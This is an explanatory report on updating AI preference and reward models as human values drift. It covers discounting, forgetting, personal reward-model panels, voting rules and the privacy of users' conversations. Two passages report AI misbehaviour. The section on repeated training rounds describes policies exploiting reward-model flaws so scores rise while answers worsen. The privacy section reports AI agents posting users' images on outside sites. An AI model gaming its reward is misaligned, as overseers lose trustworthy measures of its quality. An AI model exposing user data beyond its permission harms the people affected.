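- In a set of 10,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, the labels of one reward model suddenly gave way to those of another. Discounting stayed above 50%, and its lead reached 20 percentage points when the change came late and reversed most of the labels.
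- In a set of 15,000 comparisons about harmful requests, labels that rewarded helpfulness gave way to labels that rewarded safety. When this happened gradually, discounting led by more than 10 points.

Random guessing gets 50% right, so some of these scores are low even where the lead is large. The lead comes from giving new comparisons more weight. If preferences change at step 81 of 100, only 20% of the comparisons are new, but a discount factor of 0.95 gives them 65% of the weight. Son and colleagues also tried adding the time step to each prompt so that the model could learn how preferences depended on time, but this made no meaningful difference.

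When preferences didn't change, discounting matched the ordinary method, and the paper concludes that it does no harm where drift is too small to matter. That is true when data are plentiful, but it would not hold for the letters of condolence, where data are scarce. With a discount factor of 0.95, the paper's 10,000 comparisons still counted for as much as roughly 3,900 undiscounted ones, which was evidently enough.

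The researchers simulated all the drift in these experiments. In the tests on harmful requests, they used the date of the change to set the discount factor. Their formula gives about 0.76 for a change at step 81 and about 0.91 for a change at step 51. A developer with real data wouldn't know the date and would have to choose the factor another way, for example by leaving the latest month out of training and checking which factor best predicts that month's choices.

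Son and colleagues also prove a limit on regret, which is how much less reward the trained policy earns on average than the best policy for people's current preferences. With high probability, regret stays within a limit that is proportional to the number of parameters and to the square root of the total drift, and that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons. If the total drift stays the same, halving this limit takes 16 times as many comparisons, whereas under standard results for fixed preferences it takes only four times as many. The proof covers a much simpler kind of policy than a language model, and the developer must know an upper limit on the drift in advance to set the discount factor.

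### Following a moving reward from demonstrations

An algorithm that learns from demonstrations has to decide how far each new one should move its estimate. Suppose each of a driver's trips gives a rough figure for how many extra minutes she would accept for a scenic road. The navigation system updates its estimate by the rule

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (latest figure − old estimate)

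If the step size shrinks from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the estimate is the plain average of all her trips, which is pooling. After 1,000 trips, a new one moves the estimate by only about a thousandth of the difference. If the step size stays at 0.1, every trip moves the estimate by a tenth of the difference, however many came before. Each new trip multiplies the influence of older trips by 0.9, so a constant step is a form of discounting.

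With a constant step, the estimate also never settles. If single trips are typically off by 10 minutes, the estimate keeps varying by about 2.3 minutes even if the driver's taste never changes. A step of 0.01 would reduce this to 0.7 minutes but would take about ten times as long to follow a real change.

*Langevin Dynamics for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms* (Krishnamurthy and Yin, 2021) uses a constant step size to estimate a whole reward function. Its algorithm observes agents that are learning by taking small steps towards higher reward, and uses the direction of each step to infer which way the reward increases. It moves a point of its own in the inferred directions, giving most weight to steps that agents took near that point, and adds random noise to every move. In the long run, the point spends more time where the reward is higher, so the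 logarithm of how often it visits each place reproduces the reward function, up to scale and an additive constant.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) shows that when the reward function jumps, the result depends on how fast it jumps relative to the algorithm's step size. If jumps are rare, the algorithm has time to learn each reward function almost as if it were fixed. If they come much faster than the algorithm learns, it finds only their average. When the two speeds are similar, the algorithm follows the jumps, but its path remains random even in the mathematical limit. A navigation system that adapts over months would likewise average the tastes of a driver who wants speed on weekdays and scenery at weekends, and the resulting routes might not suit the driver at either time. It would do better to take the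 day of the week into account.

These results are proofs about what happens as the step size approaches zero. Krishnamurthy's main application is inferring the goals of an adversary's radar, which adjusts itself by a known kind of algorithm. A driver's trips don't show her improving by small, regular steps, so the results support using a constant step but don't establish which size works for human data.

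### How new training overwrites old behaviour

Developers often update a policy by training it further, because starting again costs more. Suppose the email company trains last year's policy only on new comparisons, most of them about work emails. The policy uses the same internal parameters for complaints to landlords as for work emails, and training changes those parameters to fit the new comparisons. Since few of these comparisons involve complaints, the policy can get worse at writing complaints without any increase in the loss. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines catastrophic forgetting as a sharp fall in performance on earlier tasks after training on new ones.

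Their survey compares the main remedies for forgetting. Replay mixes some of the old data into the new training. It prevents forgetting most directly, but the developer has to store people's old data, which takes space and raises privacy problems. Penalties discourage changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier tasks, and don't require stored data. A developer can also freeze the old parameters and put new behaviour in a separate module. This almost eliminates forgetting, but it makes the system larger and can prevent training on one task from improving performance on another.

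A penalty for departing from the earlier policy can preserve the preference that the update is meant to change. Last year's policy was trained with a reward difference of +1 in favour of brisk drafts and a penalty weight of β = 0.1, so it favoured them over chatty ones by about 22,000 to one. The new reward model correctly favours chatty drafts, with a difference of −1. If the company uses last year's policy as the reference, the formula for the best policy multiplies the old odds of e^10 by e^−10, which gives even odds, and the assistant will still write brisk drafts half the time. If the company instead uses the original reference policy, which had no preference, the odds are about 22,000 to one in favour of the chatty draft.

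Work on forgetting in preference training began with small tests. According to *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a method called CPPO (2024) split one dataset in two, trained a model on each half in turn and checked whether it still did well on the first half. COPR (2025) extended this to three datasets. Li and colleagues thought these tests too limited to represent real changes in values, so they trained a model on six datasets in turn, covering helpfulness, following instructions, harmlessness and truthfulness. They report that their method, LifeAlign, learned and retained preferences better than existing methods.

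LifeAlign replays stored comparisons but gives less weight to those the model already gets right. If the model gives the preferred answer a probability p, LifeAlign multiplies the comparison's ordinary loss by (1 − p)². A comparison with p = 90% therefore keeps 1% of its ordinary loss, while one with p = 10% keeps 81%. This concentrates training on what the model hasn't learned or has forgotten. After each dataset, LifeAlign adds a fifth of the new comparisons to a fixed-size store, removing the oldest when it is full.

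LifeAlign then adjusts the change that training has made to the model's parameters. It first removes small components, which are mostly noise. It then multiplies any remaining part that lies in the same directions as the changes from earlier datasets by a factor between 0 and 1, and leaves the rest as it is. For example, if earlier training moved the model along one direction, and the new change is −3 in that direction and +2 in an unrelated one, a factor of 0.5 turns the new change into −1.5 and +2.

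### Old behaviour that should go

Research on forgetting usually treats any loss of earlier behaviour as a failure. That makes sense for knowledge, since learning French shouldn't make a model worse at arithmetic. But when a model's values are updated, only some of its old behaviour should stay. For example, a company may want its email assistant to write more warmly without starting to invent facts or help users threaten their tenants.

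LifeAlign doesn't distinguish between these cases. Its stated goal is to maximise the sum of how well the model satisfies the preferences in every dataset so far, including any that people have since abandoned. Once the assistant has learned to prefer chatty drafts at 90%, a stored comparison in favour of the brisk draft counts 81 times as much as a new one in favour of the chatty draft, because the loss treats the stored one as forgotten. If every old choice favoured the brisk draft, every new one favoured the chatty draft, and old choices made up a fifth of the training data, the ordinary loss would settle on an 80% chance that people prefer the chatty draft, while LifeAlign's would settle on about 63%.

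Adjusting the parameters has the same effect. Reversing a preference probably means moving the model back along the direction in which it learned that preference, and LifeAlign shrinks the part of the update that lies along that direction. In the example above, it would halve the reversal and leave the unrelated change as it is. Chen and colleagues recognise the problem in general terms. They write that methods for updating preferences must reweight competing memories instead of treating everything a model has learned as equally reusable.

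The developer has to supply the missing information. Answers to the core questions that the company repeats in every round show which preferences have changed. The company can replay old comparisons at full weight on topics where preferences have stayed the same, and discount or drop them on topics where preferences have changed. Comparisons about lies, threats and other harm to third parties should stay at full weight even if users' answers have changed, for the same reason as in South House.

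New comparisons may also change a model too little. *Value Drifts* (2025) measured language models' stances on various topics before and after preference training. The models had already learned from demonstrations, which are example answers. Training them on either of two popular comparison datasets, with any of three common methods, left their stances almost unchanged. This finding covers only those datasets, and comparisons that consistently favour one stance may have a larger effect. Still, a company that updates only its comparisons could leave in place the values that its old demonstrations taught, so it may also need new demonstrations, despite their cost.

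One way to keep a model from forgetting is to adapt it without retraining. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) trained a model to infer a person's rewards from a few of her recent comparisons, given in its input. When her preferences change, the developer replaces the examples without changing the model's parameters. They prove that the model can keep mispredicting some people, however many examples it gets, if the examples contain only their choices. Adding response times solves this problem, because people tend to choose faster when their preference is strong.

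But the proof covers only a very simple, single-layer model, and the limitation may come more from that model than from the data. In the Bradley-Terry formula, how often someone picks an option already shows how strongly she prefers it. Response times are easy to record, though, and probably reduce the number of choices needed.

### When only some preferences change

A single discount factor for the whole archive weakens the data on people who haven't changed along with the data on those who have. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *PEARL*, address this in a system that chooses one of several chatbot answers for each user and sees a rating only for the answer it chose. Like an assistant that learns from its own logs, such a system has to try other answers now and then, and the question is which users to try them on. PEARL, published in November 2026, chooses the answer with the highest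 value of

predicted rating + 4 × recent error for this user × uncertainty about this answer

When a user's ratings match the predictions, her recent prediction error is small and the system nearly always picks the answer with the highest predicted rating. If she changes her mind, the error rises after a single bad prediction and the system starts trying other answers. In the standard method that PEARL builds on, uncertainty about a kind of answer only falls as ratings come in. PEARL raises it again when the error on a prediction exceeds the user's recent average, but only for combinations of user and answer that resemble the one it got wrong, so what the system has learned about everyone else stays intact.

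The main test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy first trained the system on part of the data and then inverted the later ratings of some users, so that their favourite answers became their least favourite. When half of the users changed, the average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 were as follows:

| Method | Average rating |
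|---|---|
| Model with no further training | 0.541 |
| Random choice | 0.542 |
| Best window (1,000 ratings) | 0.560 |
| Discounting, factor of 0.99 | about 0.58 |
| Continued training without experiments | 0.601 |
| Discounting, factor of 0.999 | about 0.62 |
| Periodic restarts | about 0.62 |
| PEARL | 0.641 |
| Best available answer every time | 0.875 |

When three-quarters of the users changed, the score of the model with no further training fell to 0.480, below the 0.537 for random choice. When nobody changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and continued training without experiments scored 0.684, so the ability to respond to change lowered PEARL's score by only 0.003.

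Windows did badly here partly because they discarded good data about the unchanged half. But the table doesn't fairly compare pooling with windows, since even the continued training used only the latest 2,000 ratings. Discounting also differed from Son and colleagues' method, because it raised the system's uncertainty about everything instead of giving old ratings less weight in training.

Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy argue that most real changes in preference are partial. Someone who stops wanting short answers, for example, still wants accurate ones. Their main tests don't include partial changes. They inverted some users' ratings, so those users disliked everything they had liked before, presumably including accuracy. The results support treating users who have changed separately, but they don't show how well PEARL would preserve one person's preference for accuracy while relearning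 her preference about length.

The email company could apply the same principle more simply by keeping a separate discount factor for each topic or user group and lowering it only where prediction errors have risen.

### Repeated rounds of training

Old comparisons also help to limit over-optimisation, whether or not values have changed. Over-optimisation occurs when a policy exploits flaws in the reward model, so that its score rises while its answers get worse. The usual remedy is to retrain the reward model on comparisons of the policy's latest answers, as Anthropic was doing about once a week in 2022.

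Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested training on old and new data together over four rounds. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges. In each round, it compared pairs of the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model on its choices, then trained a policy on that smaller model. After one round, a policy that moved far from its starting point had a negative true score, but after four rounds, true scores stayed positive even for policies that had moved equally far. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained at the end.

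Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the best results. Training on only the latest round, or on a sample of the same size from all rounds, also helped, but less. Averaging the reward models from different rounds worked less well than pooling the data, though the gap was smaller with larger reward models.

Policies were most reliable when they began each round from the original model, before any preference training. Those that continued from the previous round's policy over-optimised in the second round and never recovered, and their average true scores were no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from the original model also worked better for the email assistant, where a penalty for departing from last year's policy cancelled the new preference. A company that retrains from the original model each time pays for more computing but avoids both problems.

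The result on pooling doesn't carry over so easily to human data, because the simulated judge's preferences never changed. A comparison from the first round was as accurate in the fourth as when it was made, so extra data could only help. If the judge's preferences had reversed after the third round, three-quarters of the pooled comparisons would have been wrong.

The pooled data helped because they covered more kinds of answers, and old answers don't go out of date the way people's choices between them do. The email company can therefore keep its old pairs of drafts and ask current users to choose again. At 18 cents each, new choices for 10,000 old pairs would cost about $1,800. The company needs new choices only for topics where the core questions show a change, and can keep using its old choices for the rest.

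## Updating a panel of personal reward models

After collecting new choices from current users, the email company still has to retrain its reward model, and that single model has to serve users who disagree. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a method that addresses both problems. The developer does the expensive training once, then only updates a panel of small personal reward models, which vote on the AI system's answers.

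### How the method works

The developer begins by collecting comparisons from many people and recording who made each one. It uses them to train a few shared reward functions, f₁ to f_K, and to fit a short list of weights for each person:

personal reward = w₁ × f₁(answer) + w₂ × f₂(answer) + … + w_K × f_K(answer)

Everyone's reward model uses the same functions with different weights. Suppose the email company has two functions, one for warmth and one for brevity. The chatty draft scores 1 for warmth and 0 for brevity, and the brisk draft scores the reverse. Before the woman changed jobs, her weights were 1 for warmth and 2 for brevity, so the brisk draft led by 1. Updating her reward model after the move only requires changing the weights to 2 for warmth and 1 for brevity, which puts the chatty draft ahead by 1.

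The AI system writes several candidate answers to each request. Each personal model on the panel (Freedman calls it a jury) ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Later, when values may have changed, the developer recruits new people, asks them to judge some of the original comparisons and fits their weights. The shared functions and the language model that writes the answers stay fixed.

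The panel can only choose from the answers it gets. A policy that is 22,000 times as likely to write a brisk draft as a chatty one would include a chatty draft among ten candidates about once in 2,200 requests, however highly the panel would score it. The developer therefore has to ask for varied candidates, as Freedman did, and writing ten answers instead of one takes more computation for every request.

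### Why a few comparisons per person are enough

The shared functions, already trained on other people's data, can score an email for warmth. A new recruit's answers are needed only to estimate how much she cares about warmth. With the functions fixed, fitting her weights is an ordinary logistic regression with a handful of unknowns.

In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested this on the PRISM ratings. They learned the functions from 643 people, then fitted weights for 643 others using an average of fewer than four comparisons per person. The personal models correctly predicted 71% of the new people's other choices, compared with 61% for one model shared by everyone. On a set of Reddit summaries, the advantage for new people was smaller, at two to six percentage points.

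Choosing the questions well reduces the number needed. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that always asks the person to choose between the pair of answers for which their choice is hardest to predict from their earlier ones. Fifteen such questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. With 40 answers per person, using more than six shared functions helped little further. Most of these tests used simulated people, but 28 volunteers also took part. After 15 choices each, they preferred the personalised answers to GPT-4o's usual ones 67% of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points.

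Learning the shared functions takes many more people. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on the error that depends on the number of people as well as the number of comparisons. With a fixed number of people, some of the error remains however many comparisons each person makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the limit is lowest when each comes from a different person. But one comparison is too few to fit a person's weights, so the two stages need different data. The email company's data, with 40 comparisons from each of 500 people, is well suited to fitting weights but less suited to learning the shared functions.

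### A demonstration with three centuries

Freedman tried the method on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, using past changes as a stand-in for future ones. The six shared functions scored answers for care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. These dimensions come from a questionnaire that Atari, Haidt and colleagues developed with data from 25 populations.

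Freedman wrote the weights for each century by hand. Three-quarters of the simulated 16th-century people were traditionalists, with average weights of 1.2 on authority and purity and −1.0 on equality. In the 21st century, 70% were progressives, with average weights of 1.2 on care and equality and −0.6 on purity. Each person made 20 comparisons between answers to questions such as whether the law should punish blasphemy.

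The fitted models then ranked ten answers to each of three new questions. For the 16th century, they put 91% of pairs of answers in the same order as the person's true weights did, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure was 86% for the 20th century and 90% for the 21st.

Panels of 30 then voted under four rules. Plurality counts only first choices. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the answer with the fewest first choices and passes its votes to those voters' next choices. The Borda count gives points for every place in a ranking, and Copeland's method picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head contests. The table shows which answer, by number, won most often in 200 randomly drawn panels. Where it shows two numbers, the winner depended on the rule.

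| Question | 16th century | 20th century | 21st century | Mixed panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 or 8 |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 1 or 9 | 4 or 6 |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 4 or 9 | 3 |

The mixed panels had ten members from each century. On gender equality and marriage, the 16th century's favourite answer won under plurality and instant runoff, while the 20th century's won under Borda and Copeland. On marriage, the choice was between an answer in which the husband governs his wife as a king governs his realm and one in which he has earned the final word but should listen first. The 16th-century members agreed with one another far more than the others did, which helps under rules that rely on first choices. Adding new people to an old panel also creates a mixed panel, so the voting rule can determine whether an update changes anything.

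The demonstration shows that 20 comparisons can recover weights fairly well when the shared functions are exactly right. It doesn't show how real values changed. Freedman acknowledges that the winners for single centuries largely follow from the weights she wrote. She also fixed the six functions in advance, so the demonstration didn't test learning them from data.

Freedman did not measure any saving in money either. Fitting a few weights is much cheaper than retraining a language model, but training made up only about a ninth of the email company's yearly budget. The saving would matter more to a company with a very large model.

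### When a gain in support changes the winner

Freedman mainly used instant runoff because near-copies of an answer don't split its support, and language models often write near-copies. However, this rule can respond to a change in opinion by moving the wrong way. Suppose 100 panel members rank a chatty, a brisk and a formal draft:

| Members | Ranking before the update | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
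| 39 | Chatty, brisk, formal | The same |
| 10 | Brisk, chatty, formal | Chatty, brisk, formal |
| 25 | Brisk, formal, chatty | The same |
| 26 | Formal, chatty, brisk | The same |

Before the update, the formal draft has the fewest first choices, 26, and is eliminated. Its votes pass to the chatty draft, which beats the brisk one by 65 to 35. Ten members then switch their first choice from the brisk draft to the chatty one. The brisk draft now has the fewest first choices, 25, and is eliminated instead. Its votes pass to the formal draft, which wins by 51 to 49, so the chatty draft loses because it gained first choices.

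*The Australian Vote* (2025) explains how this happens. The winner relied on votes transferred from one rival after that rival was eliminated. By taking support from a different rival, the winner caused that one to be eliminated first and lost the transfers. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) points to the 2022 US House election in Alaska, where the winner, Peltola, could have gained votes and lost to Begich as a result. Such cases are rare in elections, and critics often dismiss them because few voters would plan one. But the same paper argues that ordinary changes of opinion during a campaign could cause them, and an updated panel changes in the same way. A panel also votes on every request, so even a rare failure would happen regularly.

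The Borda count doesn't have this problem. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the chatty draft rises from 114 points to 124 and wins both before and after the update. But near-copies can change a Borda result. The Ranked Pairs rule avoids both problems by accepting the largest head-to-head majorities first and ignoring any that contradict them. It would also choose the chatty draft both times, and a computer can calculate the result instantly.

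### How far the panel can fall behind

Freedman also proves a limit on the tracking error, which is the distance between the panel's values and those of the current population. At every time step, the developer recruits N new people, and the panel consists of everyone recruited in the last ω steps.

Doubling all of someone's weights doesn't change how she ranks answers, so only the direction of her weights matters. Each person is therefore a point on a sphere of radius 1. The distance between two groups is the smallest average distance that points would have to move to turn one group into the other. Freedman assumes that the population moves by at most δ per step. If δ is 0.02, everyone's direction could turn by about 1.1 degrees, or 1% of people could reverse their values while the rest stay the same.

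The proof goes from the panel to the population by way of two intermediate groups: the members with their true weights instead of their fitted ones, and the average population over the whole window. A direct route is never longer than one with stops, so

tracking error ≤ estimation + sampling + staleness

Estimation error is the average distance between members' fitted and true directions. Sampling error is the distance between the members' true directions and the average population during the window. Staleness is the distance between that average population and the current one.

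The limit on staleness is simple to derive. People recruited j steps ago came from a population at most j × δ away from today's. The panel has equal numbers from 0, 1, 2 and so on up to ω − 1 steps ago, so

staleness ≤ δ × (0 + 1 + … + (ω − 1)) / ω = (ω − 1) × δ / 2

With a drift of 0.02 per step and a window of six steps, the six groups are at most 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10 behind, which averages to at most 0.05. Staleness only gets that high if values keep moving in one direction. It is lower when people change their minds and then change back.

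Sampling error falls slowly as the panel grows, because a few hundred people can't cover all possible combinations of six weights. Freedman uses a result from *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017). With six weights, the error of a large panel shrinks roughly with the fifth root of its size, so doubling the panel cuts the error by only about 13%, and halving the error takes 32 times as many people. Weed and Bach also show that the error of a small panel can shrink faster, with the square root of its size, if people fall into a few tight clusters. Doubling the panel then cuts the error by 29%.

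Freedman gives no figure for estimation error, but the demonstration allows a rough guess. If pairs of answers differed equally in all directions, the share of pairs that two sets of weights ordered differently would be the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The fitted models misordered 9% to 14% of pairs, which implies errors of about 16 to 25 degrees, or distances of 0.28 to 0.44. That is roughly six to nine times the staleness in the example. The panel as a whole is probably closer to the population than this, because individual errors can partly cancel out and the bound doesn't account for that. Even so, the email company would probably gain more by asking each person more questions than by replacing the panel more often. Four times as many comparisons would roughly halve the estimation error, for about $11 more per person.

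*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises existing methods for treating each person's fitted weights as exact. A developer who recorded the uncertainty in each person's weights would at least know which panel members to ask again.

### The best window

A longer window puts more people on the panel, which lowers sampling error, but it also raises staleness. Freedman points out that a best window exists without giving a formula for it. If S is the sampling error of a panel recruited in a single step, and error falls with the fifth root of panel size, the developer wants to minimise

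S × ω^(−1/5) + (ω − 1) × δ / 2

Setting the slope to zero gives

best ω = (2S / 5δ)^(5/6)

With δ = 0.02 and an invented S of 0.4, the best window is 5.7 steps, or six in practice.

| Window | Sampling | Staleness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 3 steps | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| 6 steps | 0.28 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| 12 steps | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 24 steps | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

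For a company that recruits every quarter, six steps is a year and a half. Any window between four and eight steps gives almost the same sum, so a rough estimate of drift is good enough. If drift were ten times slower, at 0.002, the best window would be nearly ten years. Instead of removing members at a cut-off, the company could give them fewer votes as their answers age, much like discounting older data in training.

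Even a small tracking error can lead to the wrong decision when a vote is close. In the vote that the formal draft won by 51 to 49, misjudging one or two members could have changed the result. A large error may not affect the decision if nearly everyone agrees.

### When people care about something new

The bound doesn't cover the method's main weakness, which is that people may come to care about something the fixed functions can't express. Freedman defines a person's true direction as the best fit that these functions allow, so the tracking error could be zero even though the panel has missed the change.

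Suppose the email company's functions measure warmth, brevity and formality, and then users begin to dislike emails that sound as if an AI wrote them. Two drafts that are equally warm, brief and formal will get equal rewards from every member, whatever the weights, even if only one sounds AI-written. If the AI-sounding drafts also tend to be the formal ones, refitting will lower the weights on formality, and users will get informal drafts even when they are writing to their lawyers.

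In Freedman's demonstration, the 20th-century panel voted for an answer that calls it the state's "plain duty" to try and punish witches. Half of the panel's members were traditionalists who valued authority and purity, and the answer scored highly on both. Real traditionalists of that century did not want to try witches, mainly because they didn't believe in them. None of the six functions measures whether a person believes in witches, so no choice of weights could represent that disbelief.

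Even carefully researched lists of dimensions turn out to be incomplete. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) reports that the theory behind the questionnaire began with five dimensions, and that researchers later split fairness into equality and proportionality. Some have also explored liberty, honour and ownership as further dimensions. Someone who used to think that pay should follow merit might now want everyone paid the same. That is an important change, but if the panel has only one function for fairness, her weight on it might stay the same.

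An experiment by Barreto and colleagues suggests how much the choice of functions matters. They fitted personal weights to features from a reward model whose training hadn't distinguished between people. The result was no better than one model for everyone, because the features didn't capture what people disagreed about. Functions learned this year could fail in the same way in ten years, especially on matters everyone agrees on today, since the data contain no disagreement on those matters to learn from.

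### Detecting a missing function

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem in robots. In its example, a person keeps pushing a robot's arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table, but the robot has no measure of distance from the table. The method estimates how rational her pushes would be under each goal the robot can represent. If the pushes look nearly random under every goal, the robot probably can't represent what she wants.

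In a panel, the overall size of a person's weights plays this role, because larger weights mean more predictable choices. Suppose a user cares only about warmth, and a warm draft leads by 1 for her. She then starts to care about something the reward functions don't measure, which adds 2 to the warm draft's lead half the time and subtracts 2 the other half. She now picks the warm draft 95% of the time in the first case and 27% in the second, or 61% overall. A model that measures only warmth will fit a lead of 0.45, as if she cared roughly half as much about warmth as before. If all her weights shrink in proportion, her rankings stay the same, so the panel's votes won't reveal the problem.

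Carelessness also makes weights shrink, and Bobu and colleagues warn that a missing concern can look like noise until much more data arrive. The email company could use two checks together to distinguish carelessness from a missing concern. First, it could fit the weights without five of each new recruit's comparisons, then test how well they predict those five. With 500 recruits, the resulting 2,500 predictions would measure accuracy to within about two percentage points. Second, it could repeat some questions within the session. If accuracy falls from 71% to 65% but people contradict themselves no more often than earlier recruits did, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The company should then ask people to explain the choices that the models predicted wrongly.

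This only works if the questions cover the new concern. Freedman's recruits answer a selection of the original comparisons, which may all come from a time when no draft sounded like AI. Each round should therefore include some comparisons with responses from current systems.

Once the company knows what is missing, it can add a function for it. Barreto and colleagues note that their design makes it easy to add a handwritten function, such as one for factual accuracy. But existing members have no weight for the new function, and setting it to zero would assume that they don't care about what it measures. The company would have to ask them a few more questions or wait for them to leave the panel. If nobody can write the function by hand, the company has to learn it from a large new set of comparisons, the expensive step that Freedman hoped to do only once.

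## Protecting the people whose behaviour is recorded

Freedman's method describes each panel member with a few weights, which can be more revealing than the comparisons behind them. High weights on authority and purity, for instance, suggest a traditionalist. A developer who stores such weights for real people has a list of their likely politics and religion. If the developer refits the weights every year, they may also reveal roughly when someone lost her faith.

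### Why linked records reveal more

A single survey shows what someone answered on one day. Records that link everything a person has answered or done, through an account or participant number, also show their routines and changes of mind. An email company could work out when a user starts work and in which month she stopped writing warmly to her sister. Asking people for their reasons can reveal even more, including information about other people. A driver who says she avoids bends because her mother gets carsick has told a navigation company something about her mother, who never agreed to take part.

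Conversations with chatbots can reveal even more, because people explain themselves. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone with HIV. A medical form may record the infection, while a conversation may also reveal that they caught it by injecting drugs.

Removing names doesn't make such records anonymous, because dates can identify people. Suppose a meal planner has 200,000 users and shares its records with researchers, with numbers in place of names. Someone with access to the records knows that a colleague gave up meat, gave up gluten and now eats dinner at nine. If one user in 10 is vegetarian, one in 20 avoids gluten and one in five eats late, and these habits are independent, about 200 users fit the description without dates.

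Suppose he also remembers the week of each change. If one user in 500 gave up meat that week in March, one in 400 gave up gluten that week in July, and one in 100 moved dinner that week in October, the expected number of users who match by chance is 0.01. A record that matches all three changes is almost certainly hers. He can then read the rest of it, including a month in which she ate nothing between dawn and sunset and a later search for recipes suitable for gestational diabetes.

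In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (2008), Narayanan and Shmatikov showed that removing names from behavioural data doesn't always keep people anonymous. They used film ratings that Netflix had published from nearly 500,000 subscribers. Knowing eight of a subscriber's ratings and their dates was enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were up to two weeks out. For 68% of the records, two ratings were enough if the dates were accurate to within three days. Logs of what people eat, watch or drive are easier to match in this way than answers to a paid survey, because other people often see the behaviour but rarely know the answers.

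### What developers do with conversations

In July 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer conversations only if the user had explicitly agreed or the conversation had been flagged for breaking its rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator User Privacy* (2025). A month later, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to decide whether the company could train on their new and resumed conversations. Users who had not chosen by then had to do so before they could continue using the service. The company keeps conversations for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days if not.

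Anthropic presented its change to data consent on Claude.ai as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because training goes ahead unless the user turns the setting off.

King and colleagues at Stanford University examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, most of them as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' conversations by default. The evidence is thinnest for Amazon, whose written policies don't cover this, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot. Only Microsoft described removing names, addresses and similar details from conversations before training. Consumers had to ask to be excluded from training, while business customers were typically excluded unless they opted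 in.

The defaults were much the same in late 2026. Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026), a French overview, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok as using conversations by default, while Meta's rules vary by country and give people in the EU ways to object. The details below for three companies come mainly from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and *Is my data used for model training?*, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and, for Google, a Notebookcheck article.

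| Company | If the user turns training off | Feedback and human review |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No future training on old or new conversations | A thumbs up or down stores the whole conversation for up to five years |
| OpenAI | No training on new conversations | A thumbs up or down may send the whole conversation to training, even after opting out |
| Google | Conversations stay in the account for 72 hours | Conversations seen by reviewers stay for up to three years, even if the user deletes her activity |

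The rules on feedback matter most for value models, because a thumbs up or down is the kind of evidence used to train reward models. If a user has opted out of training at OpenAI but presses thumbs down on an answer about her divorce, she may be giving the company the whole conversation to train on.

Anthropic removes user IDs from feedback before using it and doesn't combine it with users' other conversations. This protects users, but the company can't tell from feedback whether someone who liked brisk answers in March disliked them in September. For research participants, however, Anthropic's 2026 policy allows it to combine survey and interview answers with account data, as ThePrint reports.

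Users would struggle to keep up with such changes. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI companies' policies are long, vague and require college-level reading skills, and that companies mostly revise them when they release products or regulators act. Terms for businesses change too. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that prompts and responses from its most capable models be kept for 30 days for safety monitoring (Anthropic, *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*). By late November, it was letting enterprise customers keep this data on their own servers (Bonifacic, 2026, *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*).

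Stored data can also leak in ways that no policy mentions. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on outside image-hosting sites. The images came from people who had not opted out of training, according to *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026). Begeek's *Des images d'utilisateurs d'OpenAI publiées sans autorisation* (2026) reports that OpenAI couldn't identify the people affected or warn them directly. This was presumably because the images were no longer linked to accounts. Removing such links makes data safer to hold, but the company may then be unable to warn the people affected by a leak.

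### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person. A record that uses a number in place of the person's name is still covered if someone could reasonably work out whose it is.

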